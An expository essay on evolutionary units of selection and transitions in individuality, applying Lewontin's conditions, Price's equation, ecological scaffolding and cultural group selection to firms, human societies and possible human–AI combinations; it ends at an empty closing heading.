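# Whether firms, platforms and AI systems can become units of selection, and who would control them

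## What a unit of selection is

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity that natural selection can act on because it belongs to a kind whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Individual organisms such as rabbits clearly qualify, but biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether genes, cells, insect colonies and whole species do, and, outside biology, whether ideas, technologies and firms do. Several times in the history of life, things that used to reproduce on their own became parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells came to form animals. Some researchers now ask whether human institutions could undergo a similar change, with firms, online platforms, AI systems or combinations of people and AI becoming new units of selection. If they did, it would matter a good deal who controlled these units and who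 was responsible for what they did.

A honeybee colony and a chain of coffee shops both have many members with different jobs, persist while individual members come and go, and compete with their neighbours. A strong colony eventually splits when a queen leaves with a swarm of workers to found a second one, much as a strong chain opens new branches. Biologists readily say that the colony reproduces, but it is less clear whether the chain has reproduced or just grown. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) writes that businesses vary and compete but "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense".

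### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve.

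Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require genes. "No particular mechanism of inheritance is specified", he wrote, and he expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. Selection does not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster. It does not even require life. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. When the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The molecules therefore met the conditions, and Lewontin thought populations, species and ecosystems could meet them too. But he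 also complained that for units other than the individual organism there was plenty of theory and almost no direct evidence, a caution that is relevant to claims about firms.

Heredity, the condition that people most easily misread, requires that offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. If every branch of the coffee chain follows the same manual exactly, a new branch resembles the branch that trained its staff no more than it resembles the others, so there is no heredity among branches for selection to act on. Any selection would be among rival chains.

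The three conditions do not guarantee change either. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith shows why in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, with the help of an equation by George Price:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + E<sub>W</sub>(ΔZ)

Z is a measurable trait, and W is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the population average. The first term is a covariance that measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves. Suppose a population has two large individuals (Z = 2) and two small ones (Z = 1). One large individual leaves a large and a small offspring, and the other leaves one large offspring. One small individual leaves one small offspring, and the other leaves none. The large individuals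 left more offspring, so the first term is +0.25. One of those offspring was small, so the second term is −0.25, and average size does not change. Similarly, the average quality of a chain's branches can stay the same even if its best branches found the most new ones, because many of the new ones are mediocre.

### What gets copied and what competes

The philosopher David Hull thought the phrase "unit of selection" covered two roles. A replicator is the thing that gets copied, such as a gene. An interactor is the thing that "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* puts it, and its success or failure determines which copies spread. In human evolution, genes are the replicators and humans are the interactors. For the coffee chain, the obvious replicators are recipes, training manuals and habits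 of work, and the interactor is the shop that pleases or annoys its customers. Dollimore (2013) uses this distinction in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* to answer two critics who deny that populations of organisations are Darwinian.

Godfrey-Smith used to find the split helpful but now thinks it is a mistake. He argues in the same chapter that Lewontin's conditions require only one kind of thing, namely entities that vary, inherit traits and differ in reproductive success. Faithful copying is one way to get inheritance, but it isn't necessary, since sexually reproducing animals evolve without copying themselves. He still finds the idea of an interactor useful for things that keep recurring without reproducing as a unit. For example, some acacia trees house ants that guard them, and new trees have to meet new ants in every generation. A firm could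 similarly be an interactor, whose fortunes determine which routines spread through an industry, even if it never has offspring.

### From clear cases to marginal ones

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and places such populations on a scale from clear, or "paradigm", cases to marginal ones. A review of the book explains three of the measures that determine a population's place on the scale: how faithfully offspring inherit features, how far success depends on a thing's own features rather than on luck or position, and whether small changes in features bring small changes in success. If small changes in features cause large, erratic changes in success, selection cannot improve a design step by step. The longer list in *Review of Peter Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian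 Populations* (2015) adds the amount of variation and the degree of competition, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that competition over reproduction is a core feature of paradigm cases.

Coffee shops do not obviously score well. A branch may thrive because a railway station opened next door, or because head office decided to spend money on it. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about culture, which the review illustrates with a song whose spread owes a lot to the record company's distribution and advertising, regardless of the tune. He thinks Darwinian models fit a society less well as power in it becomes more unequal. They also stop fitting when people draw on too many sources and rework them too cleverly, as managers do all the time, because the results then have no identifiable parents.

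The scale needs an account of reproduction. *Individuals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, carry the machinery of reproduction inside them. Collective reproducers, such as animals and bee colonies, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce (cells and bees). Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and genes, depend on outside machinery, in both cases a cell's, to copy them. The borders between the kinds are blurry.

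For collectives he proposes three marks, each of which comes in degrees:

- a bottleneck, meaning a narrow stage such as a single fertilised egg, from which the whole has to grow afresh
- specialised reproduction, where a few parts produce the next generation and the rest do not
- overall integration, including a division of labour

Humans score high on all of them. An oak has much less reproductive specialisation, and a herd of buffalo that grows and then divides scores poorly on all of them. But Godfrey-Smith is wary of dismissing the herd's growth and division as merely buffalo reproducing, because by the same reasoning, the birth of a child would be merely cells reproducing and arranging themselves in a certain way.

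The coffee chain is well integrated, and a branch manager usually cannot found a new branch without head office, which looks a little like the division between workers and queen. A single branch resembles a scaffolded reproducer, since head office, builders and suppliers do the copying. Godfrey-Smith would not count it against the branch that it hands over no material to its successor. James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents, but retroviruses such as HIV evolve readily even though the infected cell makes every piece of the new virus.

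Strawberry plants send out runners that take root and become new plants, and botanists have long disagreed over whether this is reproduction or the growth of a single plant. Godfrey-Smith's answer is that Darwinian change can happen, whatever the process is called, if the new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences. This seems the right test for the chain too, regardless of whether a new branch legally belongs to the old company. We would need to know whether branches differ, whether some give rise to more branches than others, and whether new branches resemble the particular branch they came from.

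### Selection, goals and legal standing

Evolving by natural selection, having goals and being a legal person are three different things. A gene is a unit of selection but has no goals, and a beehive evolves but has no legal standing. A company becomes a legal person when it registers, and can then own property and sign contracts even if it never founds or inspires another company. Whether a group can have goals of its own is a separate debate, which bears mainly on responsibility.

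Godfrey-Smith concludes that some organisms may not be units of selection. Many animals rely on gut bacteria that they pick up from their surroundings. On one view, the organism is the animal together with its bacteria, because they keep each other alive, but this combination does not reproduce as a unit.

"Selection" also has a looser sense that causes confusion when applied to firms. If head office tries out versions of a new menu in ten branches and imposes the most profitable one on the rest, that is variation followed by selection, but no branch has had offspring. Godfrey-Smith compares such cases to learning by trial and error, where the brain keeps a behaviour that worked but the behaviour does not copy itself. A firm can improve in this way for decades without being a unit of selection.

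### Lasting, growing and reproducing

Even when no manager is choosing, there is more than one way to outdo a rival. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, takes up a distinction that goes back to the biologist Leigh Van Valen and that Daniel McShea has recently applied to human societies. In selection by persistence, the winner lasts longer, as when a single-celled organism that can form a tough cyst survives while its competitors die out. In selection by growth, the winner gets bigger, as when one aspen spreads across a hillside faster than its neighbours. McShea's phrase for this is "fitness is fatness". In selection by reproduction, the winner leaves more offspring, and its descendants replace those of its rivals. A century-old family firm has succeeded by persistence, a chain with ten thousand branches by growth, and a company whose former employees keep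 founding similar companies by reproduction.

McShea and Nejad Kourki hold that only selection by reproduction builds complex adaptations such as eyes. Part of the reason is that an eye needs many changes that build on one another, and Godfrey-Smith points out that selection makes the next change more likely by multiplying the individuals in which it could occur. Suppose each carrier of an almost finished eye has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of producing the last mutation. With ten carriers, the mutation takes about 100,000 generations on average to appear, while with a million carriers it appears about once a generation. Persistence lacks this advantage because, when nothing multiplies, differences in success can only come from losses, so the population shrinks and has fewer members in which an improvement could appear.

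Growth is a harder case than this suggests. Mutations accumulate separately in each branch of an old oak, and each branch makes its own pollen and seeds, so a single growing tree contains diverging lineages. Nejad Kourki accepts that growth can add to a plant's fitness, partly by letting it set more seed; the problem is growth that never contributes to reproduction. McShea calls his judgements about human societies impressionistic because nobody has the data on reproduction, growth and survival that a proper comparison would need. The coffee chain's ten thousand branches give it ten thousand places where somebody might find a better way of working. Whether this produces anything complex depends on whether the better method is passed on and then improved again.

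### Transitions in individuality

In a transition in individuality, things that reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit of selection. Godfrey-Smith describes one that began perhaps 1.5 billion years ago, when a cell swallowed another. The swallowed cell's descendants include the mitochondria that power animal and plant cells. Animal bodies probably began with cells that divided and failed to separate. In honeybee colonies, the queen and the drones reproduce but the workers do not, so the bees' evolution depends largely on how the colony fares. In all these cases, the parts lost much of their independent reproduction as the whole acquired its own.

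The biologist David Queller divided these events into two types, and Rainey sets out what each requires. Fraternal transitions join relatives, like the cells of an animal body. The parts start out alike, and the difficulty is evolving a life cycle through which the group can reproduce as a whole. Egalitarian transitions join unlike partners, such as the cell and its mitochondria. The partners' reproductive interests have to align, and a way of inheriting them together has to evolve. Lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae, are only partly inherited together. They can release packets containing both partners, but the fungus may also release its own spores, which have to find new algae where they land.

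If a coffee chain became a unit of selection by binding similar shops together, it would have made a fraternal transition. A firm and the AI systems it runs on are partners of different kinds, so together they would be closer to the lichen. When the firm opens somewhere new, it might bring a copy of its old systems or buy whatever systems are available there.

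## How parts lose the ability to reproduce on their own

A lichen's fungus can reproduce outside the partnership by releasing its own spores. A tumour cell cannot live outside the body, but it multiplies inside the body at the body's expense. Both are forms of independent reproduction, and both hinder a transition in individuality. As long as some parts can leave more descendants by reproducing independently, those parts will become more common, even if the whole suffers. Biologists have identified several mechanisms that prevent one or both forms, and a small numerical example shows what these mechanisms must achieve.

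### Two groups of ten

Imagine two groups of ten individuals. Cooperators do something that benefits everyone in their group but reduces their own reproduction, while defectors get the benefit without contributing. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring on average and each cooperator leaves 0.3 fewer.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
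| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 18.4 of 23.6 (0.78) | 2.2 of 13.4 (0.16) | 20.6 of 37 (0.557) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall from 0.50 to 0.557, because the first group produces 23.6 of the 37 offspring and most of those are cooperators.

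Price's equation can separate the two effects. Gardner (2017) calls this the "levels-of-selection" approach, which Price pioneered and William Hamilton developed. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, gives a version for populations that consist of groups. Applied to the cooperators, it reads:

change in average p = Cov(W, p) + E(WΔp)

Here Δp is the change in the share of cooperators within a group, and W is the group's average number of offspring per member divided by the population average of 1.85. W is about 1.28 for the first group and 0.72 for the second. The covariance is the between-group term. Each group's p lies 0.3 from the average and its W lies 0.276 from the average in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.276, or +0.083. The within-group term is the average of Δp across the groups, weighted by W, and comes to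 −0.026. The two terms add up to the total rise of 0.057.

In this example, each group's contribution to the within-group term is −0.3 × p(1 − p), divided by 1.85. The 0.3 is a defector's advantage over a cooperator in the same group, and p(1 − p) measures how mixed the group is. If either is zero, so is the contribution. Suppose defectors lose their advantage, so that everyone in a group leaves 1 + 2p offspring. The cooperators' shares inside the groups then stay at 0.80 and 0.20, and their overall share rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Or suppose defectors keep their advantage, but one group consists of ten cooperators and the other of ten defectors. The defectors then have nobody to exploit, and the cooperators' overall share rises from 0.50 to 0.73. In both cases, nobody can gain at the expense of other members of the group, so only differences between the groups change the overall share.

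The gain in the original example would not last. If the two groups carried on, the share of cooperators in each would keep falling until almost none were left. Something has to keep renewing the differences between groups. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) explain in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* that costly cooperation does best when groups differ from one another but each is nearly uniform inside. Pooling everyone and forming new groups at random removes most of the differences between groups.

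*Beyond formal equivalence* points out that a positive between-group term does not prove that selection is acting on groups. Suppose that strong individuals leave twice as many offspring as weak ones in any group. A group with eight strong members will leave more offspring than an equally large group with two, so the between-group term will be positive even though group membership has no effect on how many offspring anyone leaves. Firms full of skilled people might outgrow their rivals for a similar reason, so researchers would have to check whether the same people would have done equally well elsewhere.

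### Bottlenecks and germ lines

A single-cell bottleneck reduces the mixing of genetically different cells within a body. A human body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells start out as copies of each other, though mutations arise as they divide. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, trace what happens to a mutation that makes cells multiply at the expense of their neighbours. In the body where it first appears, the mutant cells live among cooperative ones and may produce a large share of the reproductive cells. But each offspring grows from a single cell, so the mutation is either in all of its cells or in none. Offspring made entirely of mutant cells have no cooperative cells to exploit and do badly, so selection among organisms removes the mutation. A helpful mutation also reaches every cell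 of the offspring that inherit it, which makes it easier for selection to spread it.

The small freshwater animal *Hydra* often reproduces without a single-cell bottleneck. It grows a miniature of itself, which drops off. The miniature is made of many cells, so it can inherit a mixture of mutant and normal ones.

A separate germ line, a set of cells reserved for making eggs and sperm, keeps mutations in the rest of the body from being inherited. The roundworm *C. elegans* sets these cells aside after only four cell divisions. If experimenters remove them, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. A mutation anywhere else in its body can spread only until the worm dies. Plants make their reproductive cells much later, from tissue that also builds the rest of the plant, so mutations that arise during growth can reach the next generation. In colonial sea squirts, some cell lineages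 go further. When two colonies fuse, these lineages make only reproductive cells and contribute nothing to the shared body.

If these mechanisms allow complex bodies to evolve, organisms that have them should be more complex. Howe and colleagues tested this on 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Organisms that separated their germ line early had more cell types than others with the same number of cells. Organisms that always developed from a single cell had no more cells or cell types than those that could also reproduce by budding or splitting.

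The germ-line result is weaker than it looks, because it disappeared when the researchers left out the animals. One group of algae also evolved an early germ line without becoming comparably complex. Early separation might also help for a reason unrelated to conflict, by freeing other cells from having to stay versatile enough to make eggs and sperm. Howe and colleagues suggest that an occasional bottleneck may be enough, so an institution might still be a unit of selection even if its offshoots start with several people rather than a single founder.

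### Policing

Policing reduces the advantage of reproducing independently, even in a group whose members differ genetically. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes this in ants, bees and wasps. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She shares half her genes with her own sons but only a quarter with the queen's sons, who are her brothers, so she can gain by laying. In many species, though, workers stop each other from reproducing. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. A worker who lays anyway therefore gets few extra descendants, which is like reducing the 0.3 in the worked example to almost zero.

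The biologist Jacobus Boomsma thinks policing evolved too late to matter for the transition. In his view, the decisive step came when some insects became helpers for life and could not go back. This happened in families where the queen had a single mate for life. A daughter in such a family is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring (0.5 in both cases). Natural selection therefore favors helping whenever it produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up, and there is no conflict over it for policing to resolve.

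Bourke accepts this reasoning about helping but thinks it overlooks the possibility of replacing the queen. A worker who takes over raises offspring instead of siblings, which makes no difference to her because she is related to both by 0.5. The old queen loses because she gets grandchildren (0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers lose because they get nieces and nephews (0.25 or 0.375) instead of siblings. Early colonies were probably small, so each worker had a fair chance of inheriting the nest and may have had good reason to keep the ability to mate.

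Boomsma would reply that these colonies descended only from closed families, in which no worker mated with an outsider. Bourke doubts that anyone has established this. He also notes that bumblebee workers still have the organ that queens use to store sperm, and that few ants have lost their ovaries. Both facts fit a gradual loss of reproductive ability better than a sudden one. If he is right, parts can stay partly committed to a whole for a long time, with conflict continuing throughout.

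### Shared inheritance and dependence

Bottlenecks and policing mainly limit what a part can gain inside the whole. Partners of different kinds, such as a cell and its mitochondria, must also benefit more from staying together than from leaving. Vertical transmission, in which one partner is passed down to the other's offspring, is one way to bring this about. Human mitochondria pass from mother to child and have no other regular way into the next generation, so a mitochondrion leaves descendants in the long run only if the woman carrying it has daughters and the line of daughters continues.

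Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent also matters. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that if both parents contributed, nothing would prevent harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading. Two lineages would meet in the same egg, and the one that multiplied faster could displace the other even if it was worse for the child. Vertical transmission keeps partners together, but partners of the same kind can still compete inside the whole unless something limits the mixing of lineages.

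Gut bacteria can spread from one person to another, so a bacterium that makes its host ill may still prosper. Rainey says that people and their microbes would evolve as single units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and took in no others afterwards.

Dependence keeps parts in a group more directly, since a part that cannot survive alone will die if it leaves. Howe and colleagues call an organism obligately multicellular if its cells can no longer survive and reproduce outside the group. Obligate multicellularity has evolved only in groups that form when cells divide and stay together. Free-living cells that come together to form a group, as in slime moulds, have always kept the ability to live apart. Close relatedness thus seems to come before dependence, at least among cells.

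Total dependence does not guarantee cooperation. A tumour cell needs the body for everything and will usually die with it, but its descendants can still multiply and kill the body. Similarly, a supplier that would go bankrupt without its only customer may still be overcharging that customer.

### Two ways to count a group's success

The worked example measured a group's success by the number of offspring its members have. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this from a second measure, the number of new groups that the group produces. Bourrat's *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) compares a group that produces eight individuals in two new groups with one that produces six individuals in three new groups. The first does better when we count individuals, and the second when we count new groups. Similarly, one coffee chain might train thousands of baristas without any of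 them leaving to start another chain, while a much smaller one might inspire five new chains.

Okasha uses the two measures to describe a transition in individuality in three stages. His example, from the biologist Richard Michod, is the family of algae that includes *Volvox*, in which some living species are single-celled and others form balls of cells. In the first stage, cells do better by staying together, probably because clumps are harder for predators to eat. A clump that produces more cells also produces more clumps, so the measures agree. In the second stage, clumps acquire a life cycle, some cells specialise in reproduction while others keep the clump alive, and the measures are proportional to each other. In the third stage, the measures become independent. On Michod's strict version, a finished organism has fitness but its cells have none of their own.

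Bourrat disagrees with the last step. He argues that a group consists only of its members, so a kind of group that keeps multiplying must eventually produce more members too. When the two measures seem to diverge, researchers have usually taken them over different periods or in different environments. He allows an exception for groups that can grow without limit, which he thinks may include species. He still thinks counting groups is useful late in a transition, because working out how each cell contributes to the success of the whole becomes impractical. But he sees this as a choice about how to describe one process of selection, whereas Okasha thinks there are two processes.

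This dispute matters less for firms than it might seem, because even if the measures agree in the long run, they can give opposite results for as long as anyone is likely to study a firm. Anyone who claims that one firm has outcompeted another in an evolutionary sense should therefore say whether they counted people and shops or new firms.

### Reeds in a pond

Rainey proposes that groups began to reproduce through ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make groups behave as reproducing units before they can reproduce on their own. This explanation avoids circularity because it doesn't rely on selection among groups that already reproduced.

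He asks us to imagine a pond full of single-celled organisms that need oxygen. Oxygen is plentiful at the surface, but cells can stay there only by attaching to something, and reeds grow here and there. One cell settles on each reed and divides until its descendants form a mat. The mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells drifting from another mat then settle on the empty reed and grow into a new mat.

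None of the cells has any special ability to form a larger organism. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, so mats can differ. When a mat collapses, drifting cells start a new one in its place, so successful mats in effect have offspring. Each new mat resembles its parent because it starts from one of the parent's cells. Selection now acts on two timescales, as cells compete from one division to the next and mats compete from one collapse to the next. Fast-growing cells do well at first, but their mats soon collapse. Cells that grow more slowly and use resources to make glue can win in the long run, because their mats last longer and send out more colonists.

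*Individuality Through Ecology* describes a simpler model by Andrew Black, Bourrat and Rainey, which needs only patches of food and a way for cells to move between them. Cells die when their patch runs out of food, and the number of colonists from a patch depends on how many of its cells are still alive at dispersal. If dispersal comes late, cells that grow too fast will have starved.

Over time, mats might come to reproduce without depending on the arrangement of the reeds. They could, for example, evolve a regular life cycle in which some cells form the mat and others leave to found new ones. Rainey reports that laboratory populations have evolved such cycles. According to *Scaffolding individuality*, Bourrat says that a group has "Darwinian-like" individuality if it owes its reproduction to outside conditions, and full individuality if it has its own means of policing its members and keeping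 itself distinct.

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* proposes that a host could replace the landscape patch as the scaffold for microbes living inside it. Scaffolding may also make cooperative groups common without selecting for cooperation. In computer simulations by Jones and colleagues, a single cooperative mutant had about 4 chances in 100,000 of taking over a well-fed population, and about 4 in 100 when food was very scarce. Selection was against the mutant in both cases, but scarcity made the population so small that luck mattered more. Patchy food and occasional mixing then allowed cooperation to spread to other groups.

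### Red and green bacteria

Rainey reports a scaffolding experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in the fluorescent protein they made, one red and the other green. They put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells on a plastic plate. A well with an even mixture looked yellow.

Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample in a fresh well, which brought the number of communities back to 60. In one version of the experiment they chose the communities closest to yellow, and in the control they chose at random. They ran both versions for 35 cycles, or about ten weeks.

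When the researchers chose communities at random, green bacteria took over because they grew slightly faster. When the researchers chose by colour, yellow communities persisted. In terms of the worked example, green cells gained within communities in both versions, but a community's colour affected its chance of having offspring only in the second. There, selection among communities was strong enough to cancel the green cells' growth advantage.

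The experiment shows less about how parts lose their independence, because either strain could still grow well without the other. The red and green cells did not interact in a way that kept them in balance, so at the start a yellow community was quite likely to have offspring of another colour. Offspring inherited their parent community's colour only to the extent that the sample of 100 cells happened to match it. The researchers supplied the wells, took the samples and set the standard of success.

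Rainey expects continued selection to favour mutants that interact with the other strain and keep the mixture stable. For example, a red cell might stick to a green one, so the two would tend to travel together. The main support is a mathematical model in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*. In the model, cells evolve ways of correcting the balance of colours as a community grows, and offspring continue to resemble their parents after the outside selection ends. Nobody has yet reported this happening in the wells.

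### What people could lose

In principle, a government could build a scaffold around people too. Rainey imagines rules that assign people to groups, forbid them to change groups or have children outside their own, and make successful groups split in two. He sees almost no chance that such groups would last if enforcement stopped, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. He thinks social rules could scaffold combinations of people and AI much more easily.

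When someone says that people are becoming parts of a larger unit, "reproduction" could refer to three different things that people might lose.

The most literal form of independent reproduction is having children. Worker bees have mostly lost this ability, and Rainey calls a similar division of labour among humans "an infinitely remote possibility". Whether employees have children also matters little to most firms. A barista's children do not inherit her job or the coffee chain's recipes, so having them doesn't normally affect whether the chain produces other chains.

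A person could also lose the ability to found a rival organisation, which is closer to a cell losing the ability to leave the body and live alone. A branch manager's contract might forbid her to open a café nearby for a year, or she might be unable to get a loan or a lease. These obstacles can disappear when the contract ends or a bank agrees to lend, whereas a worker ant without ovaries cannot grow them.

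Finally, a person's practices could stop being copied elsewhere. Suppose the manager invents a quicker way to serve customers. If other cafés copy it, it can spread even if her chain goes bankrupt, but if secrecy or special equipment keeps it inside the chain, its future depends on the chain's.

A part can lose one way of reproducing and keep others. A monk may have no children but found a new monastery, and other orders may copy how he runs it. Which loss matters depends on what the proposed unit passes on. If it passes on ways of working, evidence that practices no longer spread outside it would be more revealing than evidence that its members had fewer children.

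Five questions apply to every candidate, whether a society, a firm, a platform, an AI system or a combination of people and AI. The first four test whether it is a unit of selection, and the fifth tests how far its parts have lost their independence.

1. Are there many of them? A single worldwide organisation could be highly integrated and still have no rivals for selection to compare it with.
2. Do they make new ones? Persistence and growth do not count, but copying by outside machinery does, as long as there is a definite parent.
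3. Do the new ones resemble their makers? Heredity would be weak or absent if every new café copied the current industry leader rather than the café that trained its founder.
4. Does the resemblance affect success? An offshoot may inherit its parent's logo, but this matters for selection only if the logo affects how many further offshoots there are.
5. Can the parts still reproduce outside? The answer should specify whether this means children, organisations or practices, and whether parts can also multiply inside the whole at its expense. It will often be a matter of degree, since a rule that stops most managers from starting rival cafés will probably miss a few.

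## Whether human societies and institutions are units of selection

Writers have compared societies to living bodies since Plato, and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on the comparison. Since the 1990s, some researchers have proposed that human societies are going through a transition in individuality like the ones that produced animals and bee colonies. One objection is that people move between societies and have children with outsiders, which keeps mixing the societies' genes. Supporters reply that societies differ mainly in culture, and that migration mixes cultures less thoroughly than genes.

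### Customs that survive migration

Two equally large villages might start with 80% and 20% cooperators, with a tenth of each village moving to the other every generation. If people inherit cooperation through their genes, migration alone changes the shares to 74% and 26% after one generation, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48. After ten generations the gap is about 6 points, which leaves very little difference for selection between the villages to act on. But if cooperation is a custom, newcomers can adopt the local one when they arrive, and the villages can stay different.

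In the theory of cultural group selection, groups with useful customs outlast or displace groups without them. Nejad Kourki explains that two of its main proponents, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, emphasise conformity (people adopt whatever most of their group does) and the punishment of people who break the group's rules. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, conformity would make each group less mixed, and punishment would reduce the defectors' advantage of 0.3. Conformity preserves bad customs as well as good ones, so it would push the second group towards having no cooperators. Competition between groups then has to favour the good customs. Joseph Henrich thinks this competition has gone on long enough to shape human psychology and make people better at cooperating in large groups.

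Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, distinguish "hard" group selection, which eliminates groups, from "soft" group selection, which can change a group's culture without anyone dying. A village might, for example, replace its irrigation rules with those of a richer neighbour. Soft selection helps explain how good customs could spread, but it weakens the claim that villages are the units of selection. The village that changed its rules already existed, so it is not its neighbour's offspring, and only the rules have multiplied.

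### From genes to culture

Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, also make a larger claim, which is that culture is replacing genes as the main way in which humans inherit what they need to survive. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, use a version of the breeder's equation to explain why culture has the advantage:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is how fast a trait changes, h² is the share of its variation that comes from inheritance, S measures how strongly selection favours it, and G is the generation time. For human genes, G is two or three decades. For culture, G is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If h² and S were the same for both, a technique that people pass on after a year would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait with a generation time of 25 years.

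Culture can therefore solve a problem before genes have time to adapt. Waring and Wood call this cultural pre-emption. Glasses, for instance, reduce the disadvantage of genes for poor eyesight. Culture was not always so powerful. Stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, probably because early humans lacked the genetic capacity for more elaborate culture.

Hospitals, schools and armies belong to groups, so people who depend more on culture also depend more on groups. From this, Waring and Wood infer in a 2025 *BioScience* paper that the main unit of human evolution is shifting from the person to the group. In a University of Maine article about the paper, *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks whether people's lives depend more on their genes or on the country they live in. Waring and Wood think societies might become "superorganisms"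 in the far future, but caution against treating this as progress or as inevitable.

The argument that human societies are units of selection is weakest in its step from inheritance to individuality. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) note that new systems of inheritance and new levels of individuality often, but not always, arise together. Rainey draws the same distinction. Writing, for example, greatly changed how people store and pass on information without obviously creating a new unit of selection.

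Waring and Wood propose two indices for measuring the transition. One is the share of people's characteristics that culture explains, out of everything that culture and genes explain together. The other is the share of the variation in individual fitness that lies between groups:

T<sub>ω</sub> = variance in fitness between groups / total variance in fitness

Suppose that half the people in one country have four children and half have two, while in an equally large country half have two and half have none. The average numbers of children are three and one, the variance between the countries is 1, and the total variance is 2, so T<sub>ω</sub> is 0.5. Where people live therefore makes a large difference to how many children they have. But T<sub>ω</sub> would be the same whether or not either country had ever given rise to another, so we could not conclude from even a very high value that countries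 are units of selection.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looks for a transition in the historical record. He uses three criteria that he and a colleague had previously applied to animals and insect colonies: size (the number of members), specialisation (how far members do different jobs) and inseparability (members' inability to survive and reproduce outside the society). He starts with bands of 25 to 40 hunter-gatherers with perhaps two to four roles, then follows the largest society at each point in time. Nejad Kourki counts six stages in Carmel's account.

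| Stage | Approximate date | Population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early settlements in the Levant | 15,000–12,000 years ago | 100–200 in the larger sites, a few thousand across the network | No sign of an increase |
| First towns, such as Jericho and Çatalhöyük | 10,300–8,500 years ago | At least 3,500 in Çatalhöyük at its peak | No sign of an increase |
| City-states, such as Uruk | From 5,800 years ago | About 40,000 | More than 10 |
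| Kingdoms, beginning with Egypt | From 5,100 years ago | About 0.9 million | More than 60 in later Egyptian texts |
| Empires, beginning with Persia | From 2,500 years ago | 17–35 million | Several hundred in the Roman Empire |
| Global network | Today | About 7.9 billion | Thousands |

Carmel thinks people became almost completely inseparable from their societies with the first city-states. A small group of early farmers had most of the skills they needed to start again elsewhere, but a small group of weavers or clerks from Uruk did not. He argues that once people cannot survive outside their society, their fate depends on that society's, and selection on societies becomes stronger.

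Human societies do not fit one pattern seen in animals and insect colonies, where the first specialists to evolve are reproductive ones, which appear in groups of hundreds. Human societies have thousands of occupations but no specialised reproducers, even with billions of members. Carmel's explanation, which draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka, is that societies can become more complex just through changes in their members' behaviour, so they may not need some members to give up having children.

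The table shows that societies grew, but not that selection among them caused the growth. Carmel follows only the largest society at each date, which leaves out most of the competitors that selection would have acted on. His final stage has no competitors at all, since the network includes nearly everyone. Inseparability is also mixed evidence. If no small group can leave and found an independent society, people are more dependent on their society, but the society is also less able to have independent offspring. Carmel himself says that each of his criteria could have other causes and presents the transition as a hypothesis.

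He predicts that societies that don't collapse will exert more and more control over their members. Nejad Kourki objects, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, that some of the earliest cities, including ones in Mesopotamia and the Indus Valley, were run without much top-down control. He also worries that the prediction could be self-fulfilling, because people who think losing their freedom is inevitable may not resist it.

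### McShea's four reasons for doubt

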